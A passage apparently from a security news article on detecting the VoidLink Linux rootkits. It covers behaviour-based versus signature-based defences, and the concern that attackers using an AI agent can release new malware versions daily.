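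Sysdig sells this kind of monitoring, and it didn't report how often its rules would miss VoidLink or raise false alarms. But Elastic, working from different files, also found that each part of the rootkits leaves traces. Elastic suggests, among other checks, comparing several lists of what is running on a machine, because a rootkit may hide something from one list but not another. It cautioned that some checks are only reliable when run from a system the rootkit doesn't control.

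Fast development is a bigger problem for defences that recognise particular files. VoidLink's developer put out new versions daily in December, and a fingerprint of one version may not match the next. Similarly, Trend Micro said that shutting down servers achieves less if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

Rules based on behaviour should last longer, because a new version of an implant still has to start, stay hidden and contact its operator, but they won't last indefinitely. A developer who can ask an agent for a new version every day can also ask it to change how the malware behaves, and defenders will then have to notice the change and update the rules.
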